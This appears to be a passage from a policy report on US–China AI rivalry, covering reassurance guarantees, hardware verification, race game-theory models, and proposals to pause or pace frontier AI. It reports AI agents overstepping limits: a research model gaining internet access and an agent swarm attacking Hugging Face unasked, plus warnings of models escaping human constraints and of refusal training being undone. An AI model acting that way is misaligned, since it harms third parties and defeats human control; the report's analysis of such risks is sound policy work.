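A foreclosure guarantee would make it impossible, or at least very difficult, for the leading state to trample anyone. This avoids both problems, because a state that lacks the means can't act even if the potential gains grow or a new president takes office. The United States could guarantee that its AI systems lack dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons that would defeat a nuclear deterrent, or that they would refuse to use those capabilities even on a president's orders.

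Developers don't know how to provide either guarantee. An AI that is generally good at engineering and programming tends to be good at weapons design and hacking too, unless its developers find a way to remove those skills. Training a model to refuse is also unreliable, since users often get models to do things their developers tried to prevent.

A rival would also have to believe the guarantee. It would need evidence that the American systems it knows about have the promised limits, and that there are no other systems. The second claim is much harder to prove, and might require tracking a large share of the computing power in the United States.

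Even a perfectly limited AI could help invent something dangerous. A better sensor for studying the ocean might also find submarines, and the navy could use it without AI. To rule this out, the guarantee would have to block a great deal of useful research.

AI systems also help to build their successors, so each generation would have to pass the limits on to the next. Patell and Guest warn that this could be dangerous, because the ability to change an AI's goals is an important protection against accidents. An AI that nobody could retrain to attack China might also be impossible to correct if it went wrong, so the strongest reassurance for Beijing could increase the risk that everyone loses control of AI.

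### What each measure would prove to a sceptic

Patell and Guest think several weaker measures together might be enough to reassure rivals. Private diplomatic assurances prove almost nothing, since an aggressive government would give the same ones. Regular talks are more useful for noticing change. Chinese officials who met their American counterparts every few months might notice American aims shifting, and the Americans might learn whether their assurances were working before it was too late.

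An American developer could write respect for sovereignty into its published model specification, the document that sets out how its AI should behave. The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty in the United Nations Charter. Beijing could read the new rule and would notice if it were deleted. But the Pentagon buys AI from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and a foreign government can't tell whether military versions follow the published rules. Anyone who has a model's weights can also cheaply retrain it to follow orders it was trained to refuse. And because Beijing considers Taiwan part of China, the two governments would disagree about whether an AI that helped to defend the island was breaking the rule.

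Institutional checks would prove to rivals that an attack required more people's cooperation. American checks are weak. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who starts hostilities without Congress's approval has to report them within 48 hours and normally end them within 60 days. The Obama administration said its air strikes on Libya in 2011 did not count as hostilities, and the Trump administration said it needed no approval to bomb Iran's nuclear programme in 2025. An AI-enabled first strike could be over before either deadline. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", but it covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. A one-day attack by autonomous weapons might meet neither condition.

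The rules for covert action are even looser, since a president can limit notice to eight congressional leaders and sometimes delay it. To close these gaps, Congress could pass a law requiring its consent before any first strike. This would show rivals that a president could not lawfully order one alone, although Congress might still approve one. Congress could also let more of its members see the secret programmes that would develop AI-derived weapons. But a rival could take new rules for such weapons as a sign that they are nearly ready, and be alarmed instead of reassured.

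Hardware could offer stronger proof. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a security processor that would sit beside an AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. It could confirm what the chip had run and block forbidden computations. China would suspect a hidden flaw in an American design, so each side could supply its own processor for every device, and the chip would shut down if the two processors gave different results. Each side could also build its own case, with one placed inside the other.

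Such a device could enforce a limit on model size much more easily than a ban on aggression. For example, a search for software flaws looks the same whether the user wants to fix them or exploit them. Aarne and Petrie concede that it would be hard for a chip to detect whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping parcels or bombs. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop, and most chips in use by then would lack it.

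Escrow is a reducible cost. A third party holds assets that the United States would lose if it broke its promise. If the assets were money, the third party would eventually have to return it, and an aggressive government could wait for the refund and then attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest using computer chips instead. The United States could keep them in another country indefinitely because it could still use them over the internet, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

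The stake would have to be very large. If the United States, with roughly seven times China's AI compute, kept a quarter of its chips abroad and lost them all, it would still have about five times as much. Losing its chips abroad would leave it level with China only if it kept about 86% of them there. A country with a decisive military advantage might also take the chips back by force, although it would have to act before the host could destroy them.

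More speculative proposals would build a promise not to attack into the weapons themselves. "Active shields", an idea from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, are weapons that work only for defence. A weapon that fires only after an enemy attack needs software that can identify who attacked first, and both sides would have reasons to feed it false data. A geographic limit is simpler, because a missile that disables itself over Chinese territory only has to track its own position.

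A leading state could also accept an automatic penalty, such as a switch that cuts power to American military data centres if the United States strikes first. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a somewhat similar "snapback" mechanism, which restored United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used it against Iran in 2025. The United States faced no comparable penalty when it left the deal in 2018. Getting a strong state to accept an automatic penalty is much harder than designing one for a weak state.

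The measures Washington could adopt soon would mostly show rivals that American aggression would be slower or more embarrassing. The measures that might prevent aggression require either technology that doesn't exist yet or the United States giving other countries power over its most important assets.

### Why doubt makes reassurance easier

All this assumes the rival is certain that America will become dominant. If it has any doubt, it needs less reassurance. The table uses the same invented figures as before, so B attacks only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is more than 30%.

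| B's estimate of the chance that A becomes dominant | Chance of A then trampling B that B could accept |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30% |
| 64% | 47% |
| 40% | 75% |
| 30% or less | 100% |

If B thinks A is unlikely enough to become dominant, it needs no reassurance about A's intentions. Even if B puts the chance at 64%, A can reassure it without proving that it is harmless, by showing that it is slightly more likely than not to behave well. Weak measures could be enough to show this, which is the best argument for adopting them.

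A leading state could also give its rivals more reason to think their nuclear deterrents would survive by avoiding work on tracking submarines or on nationwide missile defence. Washington and Moscow limited their missile defences for 30 years under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

Reassurance becomes harder as the need for it grows. If AI improves quickly and American companies keep saying that it will bring decisive power, B's estimate could rise from 40% to 80% within a few years, and measures that would have reassured B at 40% would no longer be enough. Some of the better measures take years to set up, so Washington would have to start on them while the danger still looked remote.

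### Whether democracies make better promises

James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) gave one reason to trust democracies more. A leader who backs down from a public commitment may suffer for it at home. Fearon called these penalties audience costs, and argued that democratic leaders can generate them more easily because voters can remove a leader from office. Democracies also debate their policies openly, and legislatures and courts can obstruct a leader who wants to change course. A foreign government can watch all this and judge how firm a promise is.

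Experiments partly support the theory. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz asked Americans about imaginary crises. They disapproved more of a president who threatened to use force and then backed down than of one who had stayed out from the start. Historical cases support the theory less. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard found in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) that audience costs rarely mattered much in real crises, because leaders avoided clear commitments and the public cared more about the policy than about consistency. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser re-examined the data on threats in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012) and found no sign that democracies' threats worked better than other states' threats.

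Most of this research concerns threats rather than promises of restraint. In *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), Jack Levy and colleagues tested a closer case, a president's promise to stay out of a conflict. Americans punished a president who made that promise and then went in, but less than one who threatened to go in and then stayed out. They might punish a president even less for betraying an adversary if the betrayal succeeded. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a rival when the United States seemed to gain from it.

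Foreign audiences might care more. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025) which suggests that the risk to a country's international reputation can make its assurances credible. But other countries normally punish a state that breaks its word by refusing to deal with it later, and a dominant state might no longer need their cooperation. It would still lose something by becoming a hated tyrant instead of a rich and admired power, but that probably wouldn't restrain an aggressive government.

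A new leader can also reverse a predecessor's promise without cheating. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, as its terms allowed, and Donald Trump left the Iran deal, which Barack Obama had not submitted to the Senate as a treaty. Libya is a more worrying example for a rival. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. In 2011 a NATO air campaign helped rebels overthrow him, and North Korea has cited his fate as a reason to keep its own weapons.

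Studies of alliances give mixed evidence on whether democracies keep their commitments more reliably. Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009) that states were more likely to break their alliances when a new leader with different supporters took power, but that this effect was much weaker in democracies. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch found in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004) that democracies were less likely to come to an ally's aid in war. Neither study provides much evidence about promises to an enemy.

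Democracies' peaceful record with one another doesn't do much to reassure authoritarian rivals either. Zeev Maoz and Bruce Russett reported in *Normative and Structural Causes of Democratic Peace* (1993) that democracies rarely fought one another but were about as prone to war in general as other states. A Chinese leader could accept that finding and still see no protection in it for China.

If an authoritarian state such as China took the lead, its government could hold to a policy for decades without worrying about elections, but outsiders would find it harder to see whether the policy had changed. Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders in 1994, when Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil, but seized Crimea 20 years later. Democracy probably makes promises somewhat more credible, mainly because outsiders can see more of what the government is doing. But the advantage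 looks much too small for a rival to stake its survival on a democracy's promise, and it shrinks further if the checks on that democracy's government weaken, as they have in the United States.

### Relying less on promises

Some strategies would make states harder to harm, so that they depend less on each other's promises. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would cooperate against shared dangers such as bioterrorism. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its whole society more resilient. It would disperse and protect data centres, strengthen cyberdefences, and prepare people and infrastructure to keep working through a disaster.

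Mazarr's promise covers less than Patell and Guest's. If Washington pledged not to bomb Chinese laboratories, Beijing would still not know how Washington would behave after building a superintelligence first. Mazarr considers that question less urgent because he expects AI to advance unevenly and in many small steps, giving neither side a sudden, comprehensive advantage. That would give both countries time to adapt, but if automated research produced a very fast jump, much of the resilience he wants might come too late.

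Frelinger and Mueller's "rideout" strategy draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, so that it could avoid disaster whichever country developed general AI first. This makes the strategy useful to a country that isn't sure it will stay ahead. It is not meant to win the race to general AI or to slow it down.

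China could learn little about American intentions from either strategy. RAND notes that resilience to AI risks may itself be a source of national advantage, so an aggressive government would want it as much as a peaceful one. Some kinds of resilience could even look threatening. Spreading out data centres does not itself endanger China, but a country that could survive Chinese retaliation would be freer to strike first.

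Resilience to attack reassures a rival most when the rival has it too. If China could keep its submarines hidden and its power grid running during a cyberattack, it would have less need to trust the United States. To reassure China, the United States could share defensive software and avoid undermining China's nuclear deterrent. Export controls on chips would hinder this, because China would need computing power for AI-based defences.

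Aarne and Petrie would use hardware to stop the gap between rivals from growing too large. They distinguish a sovereignty guarantee, which lets a state pull ahead but promises that its AI will not threaten others' security, from a balance-of-power guarantee, which prevents it from getting too far ahead in the first place. A balance-of-power guarantee could take several forms:

- Limits on the size of models, the computing power used to train them, or each country's total AI compute.
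- A requirement to share leading models, with hardware that lets other states run a model privately but not copy its weights or remove its safeguards.
- A mutual veto, in which each bloc could shut down much of the other's AI compute by refusing to renew the licences its chips need to operate.

The veto would work a little like the threat of sabotage in MAIM, but without physical attacks. A state that was falling behind could use it to make the leader slow down or share. But a hostile government could also use it to damage the other side's economy. Both sides would have to believe that no one could secretly bypass the veto. If one state found a flaw that freed its own chips, it could block any repair to the rules and become the only country not bound by them. A country that makes its own chips could also leave more openly by producing new ones without the device, but the others would probably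 have time to respond.

These guarantees handle the power shift problem better than a promise does, because they keep the shift too small to make betrayal as tempting. But they require the leader to give up much of what it was racing for, so Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer sovereignty guarantees. Lagging states have reason to press for a balance of power early, while they still have economic and military leverage. If they accept a promise about sovereignty instead and it later fails, they may be too weak to bargain for anything better. China is in a good position to ask now, because its models are only months behind American ones and it still controls rare earths. Washington has little reason to agree, because it hopes to widen its lead.

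## Whether the leader can afford to slow down

A leading state could also give up part of its lead by slowing its own AI development while researchers learn how to keep the systems under control. A slowdown is any limit on how fast or how far the technology develops, whether one state adopts it alone or several agree to it. The difficulty is that rivals may not slow down too.

### How a race turns safety into speed

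*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

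A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.6, and both know it. Enmity is 1, so A's victory is worth nothing to B. If A took precautions of 0.5, it would score 0.3, and B would take precautions just under 0.3 in order to win. A therefore has to cut its precautions to 0.2, the size of its lead. It then scores 0.6, which B cannot beat even with no precautions. A wins the race, with an 80% chance of disaster.

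If enmity falls to 0.5, A can take precautions of 0.4. B could still win by cutting its own precautions to just under 0.2, but winning that way would be worth no more to B than letting A win, which is worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5). When capabilities are public, the leader's precautions equal the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This is the simplest form of the claim that a lead allows more caution, but halving the enmity raises the leader's precautions as much as doubling the lead does.

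The table gives the average risk of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Hostility always raises the risk, and extra teams usually do. (The exception is a race in which capability counts for much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With more teams, a weak and therefore reckless winner becomes less likely.)

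The more surprising result is that the race is safest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. A leader who can see that the second team is close has to cut corners. This weakens the case for making AI projects more transparent, though the result concerns only knowledge of capabilities. Knowing that a rival is keeping to agreed precautions could make the race safer, but the model doesn't include such agreements.

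The model also assumes that every team understands the danger and would rather avoid it. A government that thinks its AI is safe will not use its lead to take precautions, however large that lead is.

### When a shared danger changes the game

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for RAND, models the United States and China in a series of games. The first is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the competition worse. The two sides might cooperate only in the last version, which includes risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

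Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly usually find it easier to cooperate, because each can punish cheating later. This may help less here, because the race could end and the winner might not have to fear punishment. But the risk of catastrophe accumulates as the race continues, which gives governments a reason to cooperate. If every year of racing carried a 5% chance of catastrophe, a government might accept that for one year in return for a large prize. Over ten years the chance would rise to about 40%, while the prize stayed the same.

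An earlier RAND model shows how large the danger has to be before slowing down makes sense. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose between a cautious pace and an accelerated one. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss. Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second 40, and that a country racing against a cautious rival has an 80% chance of coming first.

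| Shared cost | Both cautious | You race alone | Your rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 78 | 42 | 60 |
| 30 | 70 | 58 | 22 | 40 |

Racing alone raises a country's chance of coming first by 30 percentage points, a gain worth 18 units. If the shared harm from racing is 10 units, each country races whatever the other does. If it is 30, each prefers caution as long as its rival is cautious, but still races if its rival does. The main obstacle to caution is then distrust rather than the gain from racing alone, so each government needs good evidence about what the other is doing.

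In this model, a country never gains by slowing down alone, because a single racer already causes the whole shared loss. If a second racer added another 30 to that loss, a country whose rival is racing would get 22 from caution and only 10 from racing, so it should hold back even alone. Abraham and colleagues list the single-racer assumption among those that could change their results.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that competitors race however large the catastrophe would be. The catastrophe hits everyone, so it cancels out when each player compares moving first with letting a rival move first. These models differ mainly in whether one country's restraint lowers the total danger. Restraint probably does lower it somewhat, since a second reckless project adds another chance for something to go wrong, but it cannot eliminate the danger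 while the other project continues.

The leader may also have less reason to race than the follower. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a contest in which racing gives a player an advantage over a rival that pauses, but carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if that player wins. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused, and catastrophe is worth 0 to both players. With a moderate value for technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that racing alone would raise the leader's chance of winning to 94% but add a 14% chance of catastrophe. The leader would do better if both paused, even if losing were also worth 0. The follower could raise its chance of winning from 12% to 22% by racing alone, and would want to do so unless losing were worth at least two thirds as much as winning.

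So a state with a comfortable lead may be willing to slow down, but it has to persuade the follower to do the same. This is another reason for the leader to make second place tolerable for the follower.

### What a six-month pause would cost

The simplest calculation assumes the leader stops completely for six months. The last column shows the result if the follower can move at only half its usual speed during that time.

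| Lead before the pause | Share used up | Afterwards, if the follower keeps its speed | Afterwards, if the follower halves its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 200% | 3 months behind | Level |
| 6 months | 100% | Level | 3 months ahead |
| 18 months | 33% | 12 months ahead | 15 months ahead |

A partial slowdown uses up proportionately less of the lead than a full pause, so a year at half speed uses up the same amount as a six-month pause. Most current estimates put the American lead in models at three to nine months. A six-month pause would therefore use up most or all of it, unless China slowed down too.

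An American pause might also slow China, even if China didn't intend to slow down. Chinese labs learn from American models and train on their outputs, so they would have less new material to copy. If this copying matters as much as American officials say, the last column is closer to the truth. Even if the United States lost its lead in models, it would keep most of its lead in computing capacity. Parrack argues for these reasons that pacing may slow the United States little or not at all overall, but considers the objection that export controls might fail while it was holding back.

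Growing computing capacity also reduces how much time a lab loses by slowing down. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a "takeoff" from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the takeoff takes 18 months at full speed and 22 months if the lab halves the share of its chips going to capability research. The delay is only four months because the lab reaches each later stage with more chips than it would have had at full speed.

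Researchers know much less about how much the extra time would improve safety. In Gan's calibration, six months of ordinary safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 40%, and a year cuts it by nearly two thirds. These figures are assumptions, which Gan chose to match a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that strict safety rules would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If researchers learned nothing from safety research, a slowdown would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer.

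The timing of the leader's pause also matters. In the same calibration, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of a full-speed takeoff, which is a reason to save the lead for the end. But a laboratory may not know that it has reached the end, and a follower close behind could finish while the leader waited, because a lab at full speed makes the second half of the takeoff's progress in about three months. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives another reason to pause early. In its model, two evenly matched firms both pause while their AI is only slightly more capable than safety research can handle, but they race once it is far beyond that point.

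### A lead is not the same as extra time

Suppose the leader could build a dangerous system in 24 months and the follower in 30. If the leader insists on being first, it can wait until month 30. If it speeds up so that it could finish in month 18, its lead doubles to 12 months, but it still has to finish by month 30. Speeding up therefore doesn't add any time before somebody builds the system, and it may shorten that time if the follower copies the leader's discoveries.

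A faster leader gets more time to study advanced systems before the deadline, which Amodei (2026) considers valuable in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and he compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models provide much better evidence of what goes wrong.

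If chip controls delayed the follower from month 30 to month 42, the leader would have an extra year. It could use that year for safety work in a way that it could not use a lead gained through faster research, provided the follower does not respond with something worse than catching up.

### Whether leaders spend their leads on safety

Anthropic argues for a large lead partly on safety grounds. It says that if Chinese labs are level or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments may avoid regulating for fear of falling behind. The model of racing teams supports the basic idea, since in that model a leader with a close competitor takes fewer precautions.

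How long a company can slow down depends on its closest competitor. If two American companies are a few weeks apart, the leader can slow down for only a few weeks before the other catches up, even if China is two years behind both. No single company can use the country's lead over China to work on safety without losing customers to the others. Only government action or an agreement among the companies would let them use that lead.

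Recent experience is not very encouraging. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. American companies led throughout this period and used their lead to go faster. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead at many points to stay true to its mission. That may well be true, but the industry has not slowed down.

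The US government may not want to use its lead to slow down either. President Trump responded to calls for a slowdown with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Rendall and colleagues find little sign that his administration cares whether a superintelligence would share its makers' goals. The United States also did not pause when it was the only nuclear power. It kept making and improving bombs, and a few months after the first Soviet test Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb.

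Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay contains the best-known version of the plan to "cash in" part of a lead by slowing down for safety. Rendall and colleagues object that the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war. It would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules, or disarm China without unacceptable harm. It would also have to consider safety important enough to make the effort.

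### The argument that racing defeats itself

Three papers argue that racing would be a mistake even for a country that cared only about its own interests. In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing would make nuclear crises and loss of control more likely, and would leave less time and money for safety research. They also doubt that the winner could dominate the losers, partly because spies could quickly erase its advantage. Cooperation, perhaps with some carefully designed deterrence, could then bring most of the same benefits at much less risk.

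Katzke and Futerman accept the view that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, and use it to argue against racing. A technology powerful enough to defeat a nuclear state would also be extremely dangerous if its owners lost control of it, and it could let a small group overthrow democracy at home. The more powerful the technology, the more a race for it threatens what the racing country wanted to protect. This argument is stronger than saying that AI is dangerous, because supporters of racing cannot answer it by insisting that superintelligence will be decisive.

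Rendall and colleagues name three dangers: losing the race, starting a war, and losing control of the AI. They warn that competition could push states to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, much as the Soviet Union partly automated retaliation with its "dead hand" system. Weaker states that are losing ground might find this especially attractive. Racing also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for scientists in the two countries to work together on safety and for the public to debate the risks.

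These arguments are strongest against an all-out sprint. They are weaker against a country that keeps a modest lead by restricting chip sales and then moves carefully, which is closer to what Anthropic now recommends. They would also be much weaker if China were determined to build superintelligence as fast as it could, because American restraint would then lower the danger of war and of an American accident, but the danger of a Chinese accident or a Chinese victory would remain.

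### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

There is some evidence that China is trying to lead in AI. In its 2017 AI plan, China set a goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Anthropic reports that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that Chinese strategists see AI as the way for China's military to catch up with and eventually surpass America's. DeepSeek's founder has named general AI as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive has talked about superintelligence.

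China can want to lead in AI without racing to superintelligence, though, and most of its official plans are about using AI. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes the 2017 plan and the newer "AI Plus" initiative as efforts to use AI in manufacturing, health care, science, education and government services. Anthropic, though otherwise alarmed by China's ambitions, describes AI Plus similarly. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) points out that Chinese models can change the balance of influence through wide adoption alone.

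China also does not behave like a country protecting the most important weapon in history. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the secrecy and strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race are absent. Chinese labs have let anyone, including Americans, download many of their best models. If they now keep more of them private, that could be because it is hard to make money from a free model.

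Spending is harder to interpret. Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year. Chinese labs are short of both chips and capital, so the lower spending could mean either that China is not racing or that it wants to race but lacks the means.

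In November 2026 Chinese officials paid more attention to the dangers of AI. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The same month, the news site ifeng reported that China's economic planning agency would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

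A government planning to win regardless of the danger would have little reason to publish such a warning, so the essay is evidence that China is not racing, though it does not prove restraint. Beijing wants a larger say in global AI rules, and warning about shared dangers helps it get one. New laws might also regulate products but not frontier research. A better test will be whether a regulator ever forces a Chinese lab to delay a powerful model on safety grounds.

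The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the American belief that whoever reaches general AI first will win, and says it has led policymakers to treat the competition as zero-sum. Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They compare it to past cases in which foreign threats were exaggerated by groups with inside information and something to gain.

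The Chinese state is probably not racing to superintelligence now. It wants to be strong in AI and less dependent on the United States, and it seems to expect most of the benefit to come from using the technology. However, it could be racing in secret, or could start racing if it saw the United States doing so.

Even if Beijing has no plan for superintelligence, China could still overtake the United States during an American pause, because Moonshot and DeepSeek would keep training better models. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing agreement that keeps it permanently in second place.

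### What companies have done on their own

In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an accident in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

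Neither pause depended on what foreign rivals did. The second lasted 11 days, about 12% of a three-month lead or 6% of a six-month one, so a company can stop for that long without losing to China. The pauses show that a leading lab will halt its work when something has visibly gone wrong, but no leading lab has taken the much bigger step of stopping for a year as a precaution.

One company's restraint also has limited effects at home. In Gan's model, three competing labs finish the takeoff in 18 months, but they would take 69 under a common rule that served their joint interests. Each lab gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. When one lab slows to the cooperative pace, its rivals slow only partway, and much of the reduction in risk is lost.

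The model's common rule would add 51 months to the takeoff, more than twice the largest lead that Anthropic hopes for. A slowdown that long would have to include other countries besides the United States. Gan also finds that labs would slow down if they all published their discoveries at once, because nobody could get ahead, but recognises that foreign rivals could read those discoveries too.

### Proposals for a common pace

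Since a company gains little by slowing down alone, more than 1,100 people who work at frontier labs, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief reports that critics called the statement naive about China and asked why the industry needed the government to stop work that it could stop itself. The second criticism is weak if a company that stops alone mostly loses its place to a competitor. The criticism about China is stronger, because although the signatories recognise that pacing has to be international, their request does not give China a reason to take part.

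Anthropic had already called in June for an option to slow or pause AI development. An option costs nothing against rivals until somebody uses it, which makes it easier to support than an actual slowdown. Amodei went further in September, partly because of an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. His plan has three steps:

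1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

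Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" without sacrificing the American lead. All current estimates of that lead are under a year, so the United States could delay for a year and stay ahead only if China slowed down as well. Amodei proposes maintaining export controls while seeking cooperation with Beijing on safety. If the controls produced a 24-month lead, the United States could delay for a year and still be a year ahead. But that lead does not exist yet, and the same controls make Beijing less inclined to cooperate.

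Others objected to the plan for opposite reasons. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it now wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A common speed limit tends to preserve the existing ranking, so American competitors have the same reason as China to suspect a leader who proposes one. Sam Altman and Elon Musk nevertheless both responded favourably.

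On 29 September the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the first industry-wide agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no speed limit and no penalties for breaking its terms. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, since each lab would gain as much from speed as before. Extra safety work would help, but less than a slower pace. In the model, making every lab put a quarter of its computing power into safety cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, while the common pace cuts it to 4%. The gap between those results is more informative than the exact figures, which depend on the assumed starting risk. The accord covers American companies, so it places no requirements on Chinese labs, but it also does little to weaken the American companies against China.

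In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei sets out principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still rejects a pause, because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build the technology first.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a rival proposal on 30 November. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity as the measure, which is lower the better a model predicts text.

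Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and that a lab could easily game it. He also argued that it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model far better at completing tasks without making it much better at predicting text.

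This dispute matters for dealing with rivals abroad. Chinese officials would not trust a limit that American labs could evade while appearing to comply, and American officials would not trust a reassuring score reported by a Chinese lab. Outsiders can measure the perplexity of Chinese models that are available to download, but not of models that companies keep secret. An agreement among American labs alone would leave Chinese labs free to go past the limit, so its safety benefit would last about as long as the American lead.

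Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, draws the most radical conclusion from this. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Lifland therefore argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American labs should resume, but go only as fast as they must to avoid losing.

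This signal would require a sacrifice, since each month of the pause would use up a month of a short lead. A time limit would reduce the risk. By nearly all current estimates, a two-month pause would leave the United States ahead, and it would show whether China was willing to respond. The risk of a pause of several years would depend almost entirely on how China responded.

Amodei and Lifland differ most over how long safety research needs. If it needs a few months, the leader can take that time out of its own lead. If it needs a year or two, the leader has to delay its rivals or persuade them to slow down too. If it needs many years, delaying rivals will almost certainly not be enough alone, and they would have to agree to slow down.

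## Agreements between rivals to limit development

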